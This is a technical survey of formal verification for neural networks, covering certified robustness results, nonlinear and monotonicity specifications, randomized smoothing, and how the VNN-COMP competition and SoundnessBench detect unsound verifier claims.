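By 2026, verifiers had proved properties of networks much larger than the CNN-7, but the properties differ so much that size alone is a poor measure of progress. The table lists results from Ladner and colleagues, *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) and *BEAVER* (2025).

| Network | Parameters | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet-16, image classifier | 138 million | Same class after changes to between one and all 150,528 input values | 18 of 18 proved |
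| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | Same class throughout an input ball | 139 of 200 proved |
| Two vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same class for ε = 1/255 | 123 of 200 proved |
| GPT-2, language model | 124 million | Attention in the second layer, ε = 0.001 | 47.9% of 480 queries certified |
| Five language models | 4 to 70 billion | Probability of an output that breaks a rule | Upper and lower bounds |

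The first three results are from α,β-CROWN. VGGNet-16 is by far the largest image classifier among them, but its result covers 18 problems that allow different numbers of pixels to change, so it is not a certified accuracy. Some of these problems allow only one pixel to change, so the verifier has a very small input region to cover, however many weights the network has.

Transformers are harder for these methods because their attention layers multiply computed quantities with one another and apply the softmax function, so a verifier has to relax products and exponentials as well as simple activations. The benchmark's two vision transformers have only two or three layers and replace the usual layer normalization with batch normalization, which is an affine map after training. They classify about 60 percent of unmodified CIFAR-10 images correctly. The benchmark excludes images that an attack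 could break or that a simple CROWN-like method could certify, so verifying 123 of its 200 specifications does not give a certified accuracy. Another tool, ACT, reported that all 200 specifications hold. Few counterexamples can remain after this filtering, so the benchmark is a weak test of whether such claims are sound.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* certifies the behaviour of GPT-2's attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine how much each position in a text draws on the others. The method encloses the possible values in zonotopes, sets obtained by applying an affine map to a box, and tracks dependencies between positions. The 480 queries cover five inputs, twelve heads and eight positions. CROWN certified only 0.2 percent of them. The certificates stop at the second of the model's twelve layers, so they do not show that the predicted next word stays the same.

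*BEAVER* scales to language models with billions of parameters by bounding the total probability a model assigns to outputs that break a rule, such as those that leak private information or contain insecure code. The bounds are sound after every step and tighten as the search continues. They account for the random choice of an output, whereas a robustness certificate has to account for every input in a ball.

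Memory limits the size of network that bound propagation can handle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, note that standard programs for IBP, CROWN and α-CROWN keep all weights and relaxation coefficients on one graphics processor. Bounding every neuron of one layer in terms of another requires a coefficient for each pair of neurons. If both layers have 65,536 neurons (64 channels of 32 × 32 values), a full matrix of 32-bit coefficients takes about 17 gigabytes. The processors in the 2026 competition had at most 24 gigabytes of memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapt two techniques from the training of large models to spread these matrices over several processors. This allows larger networks but does not tighten the bounds, because the relaxation is unchanged.

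## Specifications beyond a margin in a norm ball

Nearly every certificate so far bounds a linear function of the logits over a ball around one input. But for any function F that is positive exactly where a property fails, a sound upper bound U ≤ 0 on F over any input set S proves that the property holds throughout S. Properties differ in how hard it is to find a useful U and in which inputs S leaves out.

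### A limit on how many inputs may change

Dvijotham and colleagues consider an attacker who may change at most k inputs, each by at most ε. This restriction changes only S. Against a linear classifier, the best attack changes the k inputs with the largest absolute weights, so F rises by ε times the sum of those absolute weights. In the first section's linear example, with weights 1 and −2 and F(x0) = −1.5, allowing one change gives V = −1.5 + 2ε instead of −1.5 + 3ε. The specification then holds up to ε = 0.75 instead of 0.5.

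This set is not convex. With two inputs and k = 1, it is a cross centred on x0. The Lagrangian method can still handle it because the input enters the relaxed objective only through a linear function. There are about 2.4 trillion ways to choose five pixels from a 784-pixel image, but sorting the possible gains finds the best five without checking every combination.

The limit can also tighten the bound. Take the two-neuron network again, with z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2, and let only one of the two inputs move away from 0, by at most 1. Both z1 and z2 now lie in [−1, 1], so the upper line of each triangle is h ≤ z/2 + 1/2, and

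h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 1 ≤ 2.

This is the exact maximum, reached at (1, 0), whereas the triangles gave 3 over the full square. The improvement comes entirely from the tighter intervals. A program that ignored the limit when computing the intervals would keep [−2, 2] and still get 3.

The attacker in this specification chooses which inputs to change. In the VGGNet-16 problems from the previous section, a random draw selected in advance which pixels could change, so the input set is an ordinary box in which the other pixels stay constant.

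### Monotonicity and two copies of a network

A network with one output is monotone if raising its inputs never lowers the output. Ladner and colleagues describe competition benchmarks that include this requirement for networks that estimate the size of a database query's result and for networks that estimate an aircraft component's remaining life from sensor readings.

Dvijotham and colleagues begin with a fixed input x0. S contains the inputs x that are at least as large as x0 in every coordinate, up to some limit, and

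F(x) = f(x0) − f(x).

The requirement that no permitted increase in the input takes the output below f(x0) is an ordinary linear specification, since f(x0) is a known number. The component-life benchmark uses a local specification of this kind, with shifts of 5 to 20 percent from a test point. A proof compares each increased input only with x0, not with other increased inputs.

To prove monotonicity throughout a region, x0 has to vary too. The specification then concerns all pairs (x, x′) with x ≤ x′ in every coordinate, and

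F(x, x′) = f(x) − f(x′).

A verifier can place two copies of the network side by side and treat their inputs, x and x′, as one input of twice the length. The condition x ≤ x′ is linear in this input, so the earlier bounding methods apply to the doubled network. VNN-LIB, the competition's specification language, could not express specifications that apply one network several times before its 2026 version.

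This specification is hard to certify because F is 0 whenever x = x′. V can therefore never be negative, and only a bound of exactly 0 proves the property. Interval bounds and the triangle relaxation both fail to reach 0 even for a single ReLU, f(x) = max(0, x), with x and x′ between −1 and 1. Separate intervals give f(x) ≤ 1 and f(x′) ≥ 0, so U = 1. The triangle relaxation gives U = 0.5, because at x = x′ = 0 it allows the first copy to output 0.5 and the second to output 0.

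Splitting on the sign of x solves this case. If x ≤ 0, then f(x) = 0 and F = −f(x′) ≤ 0. If x ≥ 0, then x′ ≥ 0 and F = x − x′ ≤ 0. A verifier can also relate the two copies directly. When z ≤ z′, the ReLU outputs satisfy 0 ≤ h′ − h ≤ z′ − z, and the inequality 0 ≤ h′ − h gives U = 0 without splitting. If neither approach succeeds, a positive bound can still be useful. For example, U = 0.02 proves that raising the inputs never lowers the output by more than 0.02.

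### Sums of digits and changes of prediction

In the digit-sum task of Dvijotham and colleagues, a classifier reads two MNIST digits and a program adds the predictions. An attacker may change both images, by at most ε_a and ε_b, and may divide a total budget between them, so ε_a + ε_b ≤ ε. The violation is the error in the sum,

|predicted digit a + predicted digit b − true sum|,

minus whatever error the specification tolerates. This function depends on two runs of the network and jumps whenever a predicted class changes, so it is not linear in the logits.

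The paper omits the details of the encoding, but one sound method needs only ordinary margin certificates. Suppose they prove that an image of a 3 must change by at least 0.05 to be read as an 8 and by at least 0.08 to be read as a 2, that an image of a 5 must change by at least 0.04 to be read as a 6, and that every other misreading needs a change of more than 0.1. If the attacker can change the two images by a total of 0.08, it cannot cause both the 8 and the 6, which together need at least 0.09, so the error in the sum is at most 5. With a total of 0.1, the certificates do not rule out both misreadings, and the bound rises to 6, since the sum could be 8 + 6 = 14 instead of 8.

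Dvijotham and colleagues computed an upper bound on V and ran an attack for an adversarially trained sigmoid network with two hidden layers. They plotted the results as two curves for one randomly chosen pair of images, gave no numerical values, and described the bounds as tight. The error is a whole number, so V is known exactly wherever the upper bound is less than 1 above the attack's result. But one pair of images gives little idea of how often that happens.

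In their other example, a network repeatedly predicts whether a GitHub repository will reach more than 40 commits within 250 days, and the attacker may change the input features by up to 3 percent at each step. The goal is to bound how many times the prediction can switch. A certificate first rules out classes that the attacker cannot reach at each step, and dynamic programming then finds the sequence of remaining classes with the most switches. If the possible answers on four days are {yes}, {yes, no}, {yes} and {no}, there can be at most three switches. A loose certificate may leave an unreachable class in the list, but this cannot lower the count, so the result is still a sound upper bound.

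### Nonlinear functions of the output

Some errors matter more than others. Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Non-linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, give the example of a self-driving car, whose vision system may safely mistake a dog for a cat but not a tree for another car. They assign each class j a distance d_j from the correct class, with distance 0 for the correct class itself, and require the expected distance to stay below a threshold τ:

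Σ P(j)·d_j ≤ τ.

Here P(j) is the probability that the softmax function assigns to class j, which is exp(y_j) divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. Multiplying both sides by that sum, which is always positive, removes the fraction and gives

F = Σ exp(y_j)·(d_j − τ).

F has the same sign as the original violation, so U ≤ 0 still proves the specification, although the size of U no longer measures a distance.

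For example, let the correct class be ship, with distances of 0.1 for truck and 1 for bird, and let τ = 0.23. Then

F = −0.23·exp(y_ship) − 0.13·exp(y_truck) + 0.77·exp(y_bird).

If the network's bounds put the ship logit in [3, 4], the truck logit in [2, 4] and the bird logit in [0, 1], F is at most about −3.5 and the specification holds. These bounds do not prove the margin property, since they allow the truck logit to exceed the ship logit.

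Here the ends of the intervals were enough. To keep the connection between the logits and the rest of the network, Qin and colleagues replace each exponential by a new variable a, which must satisfy

exp(y) ≤ a ≤ the chord of exp between l and u,

where [l, u] is the logit's interval. The exponential is convex, so it lies below its chord and the real value always satisfies both conditions. Classes with d_j below τ have negative coefficients, so the maximization pushes their a down to the exact exponential. Looseness at this step comes only from the more distant classes, whose a rises to the chord. On [0, 1] the chord is 1.86 at the midpoint, against a true value of 1.65. On [0, 4] it is 27.8 against 7.4, so good logit bounds matter a great deal.

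Their physical example is a network that predicts the next state of a damped pendulum. Friction can only remove energy, so F is the predicted state's energy minus the current state's energy, where

energy = m·g·height + ½·m·l²·(angular velocity)².

This F depends on both the input and the output, and it contains squared terms. Qin and colleagues replace each product of two variables with a new variable, restrict it with linear inequalities derived from the original variables' intervals, and add a semidefinite constraint that links all the products.

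They measured looseness as the share of test examples that an attack failed to break minus the share that they verified. For the pendulum, they compared the verified share with the result of a search over a grid of 239,000 points.

| Specification | Radius of the input ball | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected distance between classes, CIFAR-10, τ = 0.23 | up to 6/255 | below 0.9 |
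| Expected error in the sum of two digits at most 1 | up to 2/255 | below 1.5 |
| Expected error in the sum of two digits at most 1 | 6/255 | about 13 |
| Pendulum does not gain energy | 0.02 | 3.98 |
| Pendulum does not gain energy | 0.06 | 22.05 |

The results for the first two specifications benefit from training the networks with Wong and Kolter's method, which encourages tight bounds. Qin and colleagues suspect that the digit-sum result worsens because the expected error multiplies probabilities from two images, and their relaxation handles such products poorly. For the pendulum at radius 0.02, they verified 70.00 percent of examples, and a grid search found no violation for 73.98 percent. The second number is an upper limit on the share that satisfies the specification, like the result of an attack, because the search, which they call exhaustive, could miss a violation between grid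 points. The paper also reports that 64.16 percent were verified at radius 0.06, which is inconsistent with these numbers because adding 22.05 points would mean that more examples satisfy the specification in the larger ball than in the smaller one.

An "or" in the specification makes F nonlinear in a different way. In a competition benchmark based on the object detector YOLO, at least one of the network's 845 predicted bounding boxes must still identify the object with enough confidence, so F is the smallest of the boxes' violations. Bounding each box's violation separately proves the property only if a single box works for every input in the set. Suppose two boxes have violations x and −x, with x between −1 and 1. At every input one of them is at most 0, so the property holds, but each has a maximum of 1. The verifier has to bound the minimum itself or split the inputs by the sign of x.

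### Changes that a norm ball leaves out

A richer property doesn't help if the input set S omits inputs that the system will receive. Qin and colleagues say they would prefer to verify all "reasonable" inputs, but they find no usable definition of a reasonable input to a digit classifier. They settle for balls around test images, assuming that images close to real ones are also reasonable. The usual objection is that even if this is true, the balls leave out other reasonable images, because a new viewpoint, different lighting or a partly hidden object can change many pixels by a large amount.

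Shifting an image by one pixel can take it far outside the ball of radius 8/255. If a row of pixels with brightnesses 0, 0, 1, 1 moves one place to the right, it becomes 0, 0, 0, 1, and one pixel has changed by the full brightness range. Enlarging the ball does not solve this, because at ε = 0.5 the ball around every image contains the uniform grey image with all brightnesses equal to 0.5. A classifier cannot give this grey image two labels, so it cannot satisfy the specification for images of two different classes.

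Researchers have responded by defining S through the change they care about. MetaRoom, a benchmark for indoor robots, defines it through camera motion. It uses a dense cloud of coloured points to compute what a camera would see as it moves along one axis or rotates about another. For each small range of motion, it records the lowest and highest value of every pixel, and the verifier must prove that a 20-class convolutional network gives the same answer for every image within these limits.

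The resulting set is a box with sides of different lengths, so the usual verifiers can handle it. But the box also contains many images the camera cannot produce, because it lets all 5,376 values in the image vary independently when a single number, the camera's position, determines them all. Suppose that one pixel rises from 0 to 1 as the camera moves while another falls from 1 to 0 at the same rate, and let F be their sum minus 1.5. On the real images F is always −0.5, but in the box both pixels can be 1, where F is 0.5. Like any relaxation, the box can therefore leave a true specification unproved.

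The certified motions are also tiny. Ladner and colleagues give 0.00001 metres (a hundredth of a millimetre) and 0.00025 degrees as examples. If each proof covered that distance in both directions, certifying one centimetre of travel would take 500 proofs. MetaRoom shows how to state a specification about camera motion, but at these radii its certificates cover much less movement than a robot makes.

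A generative model can describe changes that are hard to write as equations. In another benchmark, one network applies a shearing distortion to a handwritten digit and a second network classifies the result. The verifier treats the two as a single network whose input set is a ball of distortion settings. The certificate covers every image that the first network produces from those settings, but it does not establish whether these images resemble the distortions of real handwriting.

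The safeNLP benchmark has a similar problem with text. It starts with generated rewordings of a sentence, represents each as a vector, and takes the smallest box that contains all the vectors. The verifier must prove that a small classifier gives the same answer throughout this box. Much of the box may not correspond to any sentence, and it may leave out rewordings that were not generated.

### A controller's whole state space

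If the input is a handful of physical quantities, S can be the whole range in which the system operates, and there is no need to choose test examples. The Cersyve benchmark does this for nine control tasks whose states consist of two to six numbers. Each task comes with a safety certificate, which here means a network B that marks some states as safe, and the verifier has to prove two things about it:

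- every state that B marks as safe satisfies the task's safety constraint;
- if B marks the current state as safe, it also marks the next state as safe.

Together these imply that a system starting in a marked state stays safe at every later step.

The second property is an implication, but a single F can express it. Suppose B marks a state s as safe when B(s) ≤ 0, and let F(s) = min(−B(s), B(s′)), where s′ is the next state. If F is negative everywhere, then B(s′) is negative whenever B(s) ≤ 0.

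One example is a system whose state s is a number between −3 and 3 that halves at every step, with B(s) = |s| − 1 and the safety constraint |s| ≤ 2. The first property holds because every marked state has |s| ≤ 1. The second holds because F(s), the smaller of 1 − |s| and |s|/2 − 1, has a maximum of −1/3, at |s| = 4/3. Checking a single step therefore proves that the system stays safe for any number of steps from a marked state.

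Three tools, including α,β-CROWN, solved all 12 Cersyve problems in the competition, proving six specifications and finding counterexamples to the other six. Verifying a whole state space is therefore already practical for controllers with a few state variables.

This approach answers the objection about test examples but moves some of the assumptions into the model of the system, because the verifier needs equations for the system's motion to compute s′. If the real state in the example grew by 10 percent per step instead of halving, the proof would not apply to the machine, even though it would be valid for the equations. A small error can be harmless, since with an unmodelled disturbance of at most 0.4 per step, a marked state still moves to a state with |s′| ≤ 0.9. But someone has to establish the disturbance limit by studying the machine, and the controller must also receive an accurate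 measurement of the state.

### Proving a statement about a probability

Some specifications concern a network that makes random choices. A Bayesian neural network draws its weights from a probability distribution, and a dropout network switches off randomly chosen neurons. Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021), in *Make Sure You’re Unsure*, verify such networks and also allow random inputs, such as readings from a noisy sensor. Their specification has the form

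for every input distribution p in a given set, ψ(output distribution for p) ≤ 0.

The function ψ replaces F, and V is the largest value of ψ over the set of distributions. For robust classification, each p puts all its probability on one input in the ball, and ψ is the expected softmax probability of a rival class minus that of the correct class. Although the specification involves probabilities, an upper bound U ≤ 0 proves it with certainty.

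Berrada and colleagues find such a bound by extending the method of Lagrange multipliers. Each layer's multiplier is a function of that layer's values, and it penalizes violations of equations that relate probability distributions. Weak duality still holds, so every choice of these functions gives a sound bound. Linear functions are easy to handle, but more complicated ones can give tighter bounds. The best choice gives the exact value when ψ is an expected value.

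Suppose a random layer outputs a number X drawn from a normal distribution with centre 1 and standard deviation 1, truncated to [0, 1]. We want an upper bound on the expected value of exp(−X). If we ignore the probabilities and take the worst case, X = 0, the bound is 1. A linear multiplier amounts to using the chord exp(−X) ≤ 1 − 0.632X. The mean of X is about 0.54, so this bounds the expected value by 0.66. The exact value is about 0.61.

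A version of this example appears in the paper with a bound of 0.37, which is below the exact value. The calculation uses 1, the centre of the normal distribution, as the mean of X, but restricting X to values below 1 lowers its mean. The error does not affect the general theorem, but it shows that an expected value in a certificate must be calculated exactly or safely bounded.

In experiments by Berrada and colleagues, the method certified more images than an earlier technique based on linear bound propagation. For a Bayesian MNIST network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons, at ε = 0.025, it certified 74.6 percent of the first 500 test images, compared with 60.2 percent for the earlier technique. The computation took about 520 seconds, compared with 16 for the earlier technique. The method requires bounded distributions, so they truncated each weight's normal distribution at three standard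 deviations, and the certificate applies to the network with these truncated weights. The certificate also applies to the exact average over all possible weights. A deployed system that averages a few random draws only approximates this average and can give a different answer when the classes are close. Berrada and colleagues warn that a poor model of the uncertainty can lead people to overestimate a system's reliability, with possibly catastrophic results.

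### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing uses probability to obtain the certificate itself. It starts from any classifier, called the base classifier, and builds a new one. To classify x, the smoothed classifier adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every input coordinate and returns the class that the base classifier is most likely to give. If this class has probability at least p at x0, with p above 1/2, the smoothed classifier returns the same class at every input within Euclidean distance

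R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

The formula comes from the worst-case base classifier. For an attack in a given direction, the Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that, among all base classifiers that return the class with probability p at x0, the one whose probability falls fastest has a flat boundary perpendicular to that direction. If the boundary is at distance t from x0, the noisy input stays on the correct side with probability Φ(t/σ). Setting this equal to p gives t = σ·Φ⁻¹(p). After the attacker moves the input by r, the probability is Φ((t − r)/σ), which is above 1/2 when r < t. No other base classifier with the same p does worse, so R = t is sound for all of them.

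This argument is deterministic, but p is unknown for a large network, and sampling has to supply a lower bound on it. Let σ = 0.5 and suppose the base classifier gives the correct class for all 1,000 noisy copies of an image. If the true probability were p, this would happen with probability p^1000, which is below 0.001 whenever p is below 0.9931. At a confidence level of 99.9 percent, we can therefore use p = 0.9931, which gives

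R = 0.5 × 2.46 ≈ 1.23.

With 10,000 samples that all agree, R grows only to about 1.60. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the Euclidean ball of radius 1.23 contains the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1.23/√3072 ≈ 0.022, or about 5.7 brightness steps out of 255.

The calculation treats the base classifier as a black box, so it works for networks that are far too large for bound propagation. But for each image, there is at most a 0.1 percent chance that unlucky sampling produces a certified radius that is too large. A test set of 10,000 images would have up to ten such errors on average, with no indication of which images are affected.

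The certificate also does not cover the base classifier's answer on the image without noise. A system has to use the smoothed classifier to benefit from the guarantee, which means running the base network many times for each prediction. Those random samples can produce the wrong class, so the prediction has its own chance of error in addition to the certificate's.

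## How false claims of verification are caught

In VNN-COMP 2023, the verifier Marabou reported that every specification in the vision-transformer benchmark holds. No entrant found a counterexample, so nothing in the results contradicted the claim. Zhou and colleagues write that Marabou later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver it relied on. The specifications may still hold, but Marabou had not proved them.

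Marabou's developers suspect that the fault lies in its connection to the quadratic programming engine of Gurobi, a commercial optimization program, though the exact fault remains unknown. Such a verifier uses the solver to search for values that the relaxation allows but that violate the specification, and it treats a result of "none" as a proof. An error in translating the query or reading the result can therefore make the verifier wrongly report that the specification holds.

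A false "violated" is much easier to catch than a false "holds", because anyone can run the network on the claimed counterexample. A "holds" answer may depend on bounds for thousands of cases, but it usually comes with nothing the user can check. Researchers have therefore mostly checked verifiers against each other. If one answers "holds" and another finds a counterexample, the first is wrong. This method could hardly work for the vision transformers, because their benchmark leaves out images for which an attack found a counterexample.

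### Networks with planted counterexamples

Zhou and colleagues created SoundnessBench to test verifiers on specifications known to be false. It contains 26 small networks, including convolutional networks, fully connected networks and vision transformers, with 10 to 75 inputs each. The data are random points with random labels from two classes. For each network, ten examples have a planted counterexample near a corner of the input ball, and ten regular examples have none, so a developer cannot assume that every specification is false.

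Two techniques let the training hide a planted point from attacks.

- The loss stops rewarding the wrong class once its logit leads by 0.01 at the planted point. A larger lead tends to make the point easier for an attack to find.
- The network trains on the results of up to 300 recent attacks on each example, because training only on the latest one often undoes what the network learned from earlier ones.

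In a comparison on one convolutional architecture, networks trained without the cap on the lead averaged at most 1.2 hidden counterexamples out of a possible ten, while those trained with it averaged between 5.8 and 10. Training that stored ten or fewer past attacks produced no hidden counterexamples.

After training, the researchers ran much stronger attacks, including AutoAttack and projected gradient descent with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps. They kept the 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples that these attacks missed. The misclassified regions are tiny. On one network with 25 inputs and ε = 0.5, the average distance from a planted point to the nearest correctly classified input was about 0.00026. A cube extending that far in each direction would fill about one part in 10^82 of the input ball, so random sampling has essentially no chance of hitting it.

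### The bugs in three verifiers

The table gives the number of false "holds" answers. Two of the tools ran in two versions, one splitting problems by the signs of neurons and the other dividing the input ball. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou do not support the vision transformers, so they were tested on 20 fewer problems.

| Verifier | False "holds" | Problems with a hidden counterexample | Networks affected |
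|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | 10 | 206 | Average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 7 | 206 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | 10 | 206 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 4 | 206 | Average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | 206 | Tanh, vision transformers |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | 186 | None |
| PyRAT | 0 | 186 | None |

The errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT had the same cause. Both compute bounds with the auto_LiRPA package, which mishandled average pooling. An average pooling layer replaces each small window of values with its mean, and its stride is the distance from one window to the next. The package calculated bounds as if the stride always equalled the width of the window. When it didn't, the package returned wrong bounds without warning.

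Such an assumption can make a bound too low. Suppose a simple network averages x1 with x2, averages x2 with x3, and adds the two results. If each input lies between −1 and 1, the sum can reach 2, because x2 contributes to both averages. A program that assumes the windows don't overlap might count x2 only once and report a maximum of 1.5.

Comparing α,β-CROWN with NeuralSAT would not have revealed this bug, since the two tools agreed on many of the wrong answers. Agreement between verifiers that share code is therefore weak evidence that their answers are correct. auto_LiRPA's developers used the test cases to fix the bug, and both verifiers now include the fix.

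The 2023 version of Marabou claimed to have proved 19 of the 20 false specifications for vision transformers, along with all 20 of the regular ones. It also made ten false claims about a network with tanh activations. The 2024 version made none, but it could not process the transformers.

### What passing the test leaves open

A verifier passes SoundnessBench if it never answers "holds" for a problem with a planted counterexample, so it can pass by running out of time. PyRAT proved only about 34 of the 240 regular specifications that it could process, and neither PyRAT nor the 2024 version of Marabou proved any of the 40 for networks with average pooling. Their lack of false claims on those networks is therefore weak evidence that their pooling code is correct.

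Zhou and colleagues measured how large an error must be for the benchmark to reveal it. They altered α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to shrink the input ball and the hidden neurons' intervals by a chosen fraction, which makes the bounds unsound. On four convolutional networks, the altered programs made their first false claim only when the fraction reached between 26 and 50 percent. But shrinking the ball by just over 2 percent is enough to exclude the planted points, because each of their coordinates lies at least 98 percent of the way to the edge. The faulty verifiers probably went undetected below the 26 to 50 percent range because their bounds were still too loose to prove anything within 100 seconds.

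The researchers also made the programs discard a random share of the new cases in each round of branch and bound. The benchmark exposed this error only when the share reached 38 to 45 percent, so a real bug that skips one case in a hundred could easily go undetected.

Ladner and colleagues describe SAT ReLU, a benchmark of 100 networks that each encode a logical formula. A counterexample to the specification exists exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. The benchmark has 50 satisfiable formulas and 50 unsatisfiable ones, so the correct verdict is known for every network. But the counterexamples are fairly easy to find, and eight tools in the 2026 competition found all 50. If a verifier starts with an attack and the attack succeeds, it answers "violated" before it computes any bounds.

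Checking the bounds inside a verifier's calculation can also expose bugs, even without a counterexample to the specification. ACT, another entrant in 2026, runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the values stay within the bounds it has computed. This could catch the bug imagined earlier for the two-neuron network with a correct logit of 1.5, where the interval [−0.5, 0.5] for z1 and z2 led to a false proof. The input (0.6, 0) isn't a counterexample, since F = 1.2 − 1.5 = −0.3, but it gives z1 = 0.6, which is outside the interval. The check could still miss a verifier that skips a case, because the bounds in the remaining cases may all be right.

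Once a false claim is discovered, the tool DelBugV can help developers find the cause by shrinking the network while preserving the error.

### Why "unsat" means that the specification holds

A file in VNN-LIB, the competition's specification language, describes a counterexample, and the verifier has to decide whether one exists. For the two-neuron network with a correct logit of 2.5, the file would ask for inputs x1 and x2 between −1 and 1 such that

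h1 + h2 ≥ 2.5.

No such input exists, so the right answer is "unsat" (unsatisfiable). If the correct logit is 1.5, the condition becomes h1 + h2 ≥ 1.5. The input (1, 0) satisfies it, so the answer is "sat" and the specification is violated.

For a classifier with ten classes, the file joins nine conditions with "or", one for each rival class. The answer "unsat" means that no rival can win anywhere in the ball. If the file omits a rival, "unsat" does not rule out that rival winning. If a typo makes an input's lower limit larger than its upper limit, no input satisfies the limits, so "unsat" is correct but proves nothing about the network. Comparing verifiers does not reveal either mistake, because they all read the same file.

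Different verifiers could also read the same file differently. The first version of VNN-LIB had no precisely defined syntax and no standard parser, so every team wrote its own, and these parsers differed subtly in what they accepted. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and ready-made parsers for several programming languages.

### Points, penalties and unchallenged answers

A correct answer of either kind earns 10 points, an incorrect one loses 150, and a timeout or "unknown" scores zero. Kaulen and colleagues give the same scores for 2025. With these scores, a risky answer gains points on average only if the chance of a penalty is below 1 in 16.

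The organizers generally don't know the right answers in advance. When tools disagree, the one that answers "sat" must back its answer with a counterexample. If the counterexample is valid, every tool that answered "unsat" is wrong. If not, the "sat" answer is wrong. This is a sensible way to settle disagreements, but a false "unsat" goes unpenalized unless another tool finds a counterexample.

The 2026 results give a rough estimate of this gap. On four of the 24 benchmarks in the main track, no tool found a counterexample. A program that answered "unsat" to every problem without analyzing it would have received full marks on those four. It would also have kept a positive score on one or two others where counterexamples are rare. A negative total on a benchmark counts as zero, so the program would have finished with about 475 points out of 2,400, more than the 451 scored by SobolBox, a real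 entrant.

On the vision-transformer benchmark, one of the four, ACT's 200 unchallenged "unsat" answers earned the full 100 points, and α,β-CROWN's 123 earned 61.5. Nobody has shown that any of ACT's answers is wrong, but they are surprising because ACT proved only 35 specifications on the CIFAR-100 residual networks, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. The scores don't show whether ACT's result is a major advance or a repeat of the 2023 error.

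### Two contradictory answers, both correct

To check a counterexample, the organizers run the network on the submitted input and ignore any outputs the tool reports. Because computers round numbers, earlier competitions accepted inputs and outputs that missed the stated limits by up to a small tolerance. As a result, "sat" and "unsat" could both count as correct answers to the same problem.

Suppose a network computes y = 100x for an input x between 0 and 1, and a counterexample must have y ≥ 100.005. The largest possible output is 100, so a tool that reports "unsat" is correct. But the rules allow every limit to be missed by 0.0001. Another tool submits x = 1.0001, where y = 100.01, and the organizers accept it. The tolerance slightly enlarged the input set, and the network multiplied that change by 100. The first tool's proof still holds for the original specification, because the accepted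 counterexample lies outside the original input set.

Since 2026, a counterexample has had to satisfy the input limits exactly, so x = 1.0001 is no longer valid. The organizers still allow a tolerance of 0.0001 on the output. If the condition in the example were y ≥ 100.00005, the permitted input x = 1 would miss it by only 0.00005. A tool that submitted this input would receive its 10 points, but the organizers would no longer treat the specification as violated. They could not use this answer to penalize a tool that answered "unsat", so that tool could also score.

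Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. The network run that decides these cases also uses rounded arithmetic, so another program or processor might give a slightly different output. Fixing the software version and running every check on a CPU makes the verdicts reproducible but not exact.

### Incorrect results in 2026

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer in the main track. The count includes missing and invalid counterexamples, so it does not measure soundness alone.

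| Tool | Incorrect results | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, including 661 on safeNLP |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | safeNLP 86, SoundnessBench 8 |
| nnenum | 58 | safeNLP 54, three other benchmarks 4 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | Sheared digits 7, aircraft collision avoidance 3 |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generation |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

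Most of Agate's large penalty total probably has little to do with false proofs. Its developer attributes the invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that prepared them for submission. On safeNLP, the text benchmark, other tools found 662 violated specifications and Agate received 661 penalties, so it seems to have detected nearly all the violations but recorded the inputs incorrectly.

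For some other tools, the published totals narrow down what went wrong. On the aircraft benchmark, three verifiers each solved all 186 problems and found 47 violated specifications. ACT received credit for 46 of these, so at least two of its three penalties must have been for claiming a violation of a specification that holds. NeuralSAT's record on safeNLP is more worrying, because at least 58 of its 86 penalties were for specifications that are violated. These could be false "unsat" answers or invalid counterexamples, and the totals do not show which.

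The competition also included a new version of SoundnessBench, with 60 problems on two networks. α,β-CROWN's developers proposed it.

| Tool | Correct "unsat" | Valid counterexamples | Penalties | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 | 530 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 | 440 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 | 210 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 | 140 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 | 140 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 | 110 |
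| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 | −930 |

α,β-CROWN solved the most problems, but its single penalty cost it first place on its own team's benchmark. Here too, a penalty could mean a false proof or a faulty counterexample.

SuperSimple's ordinary gradient attack found no counterexamples, whereas α,β-CROWN found 45 and Vibecheck 39, so the planted points are no longer hidden from the strongest tools. Zhou and colleagues had anticipated this and recommend training new networks against any attack that succeeds. But the organizers could use the discovered counterexamples to penalize false "unsat" answers. Ladner and colleagues suggest that future competitions could score such benchmarks directly against the known answers.

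### "Unsat" answers without a proof

SobolBox gives "unsat" answers that its developer calls unsound. It treats the network as a black box, evaluates it at points spread evenly through the input set, and then searches for higher and lower outputs near the most promising points. If the range of outputs it has found excludes a violation, it answers "unsat". SobolBox is therefore using a lower bound on V as if it were an upper bound.

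Sampling can fail even with one input. Suppose F is −1 everywhere between 0 and 1 except on a spike of width 0.001, where it rises above 0. A hundred evenly spaced points are 0.01 apart, so they miss a randomly placed spike about nine times in ten. When they miss, following the slope from those points does not help, because F is flat there.

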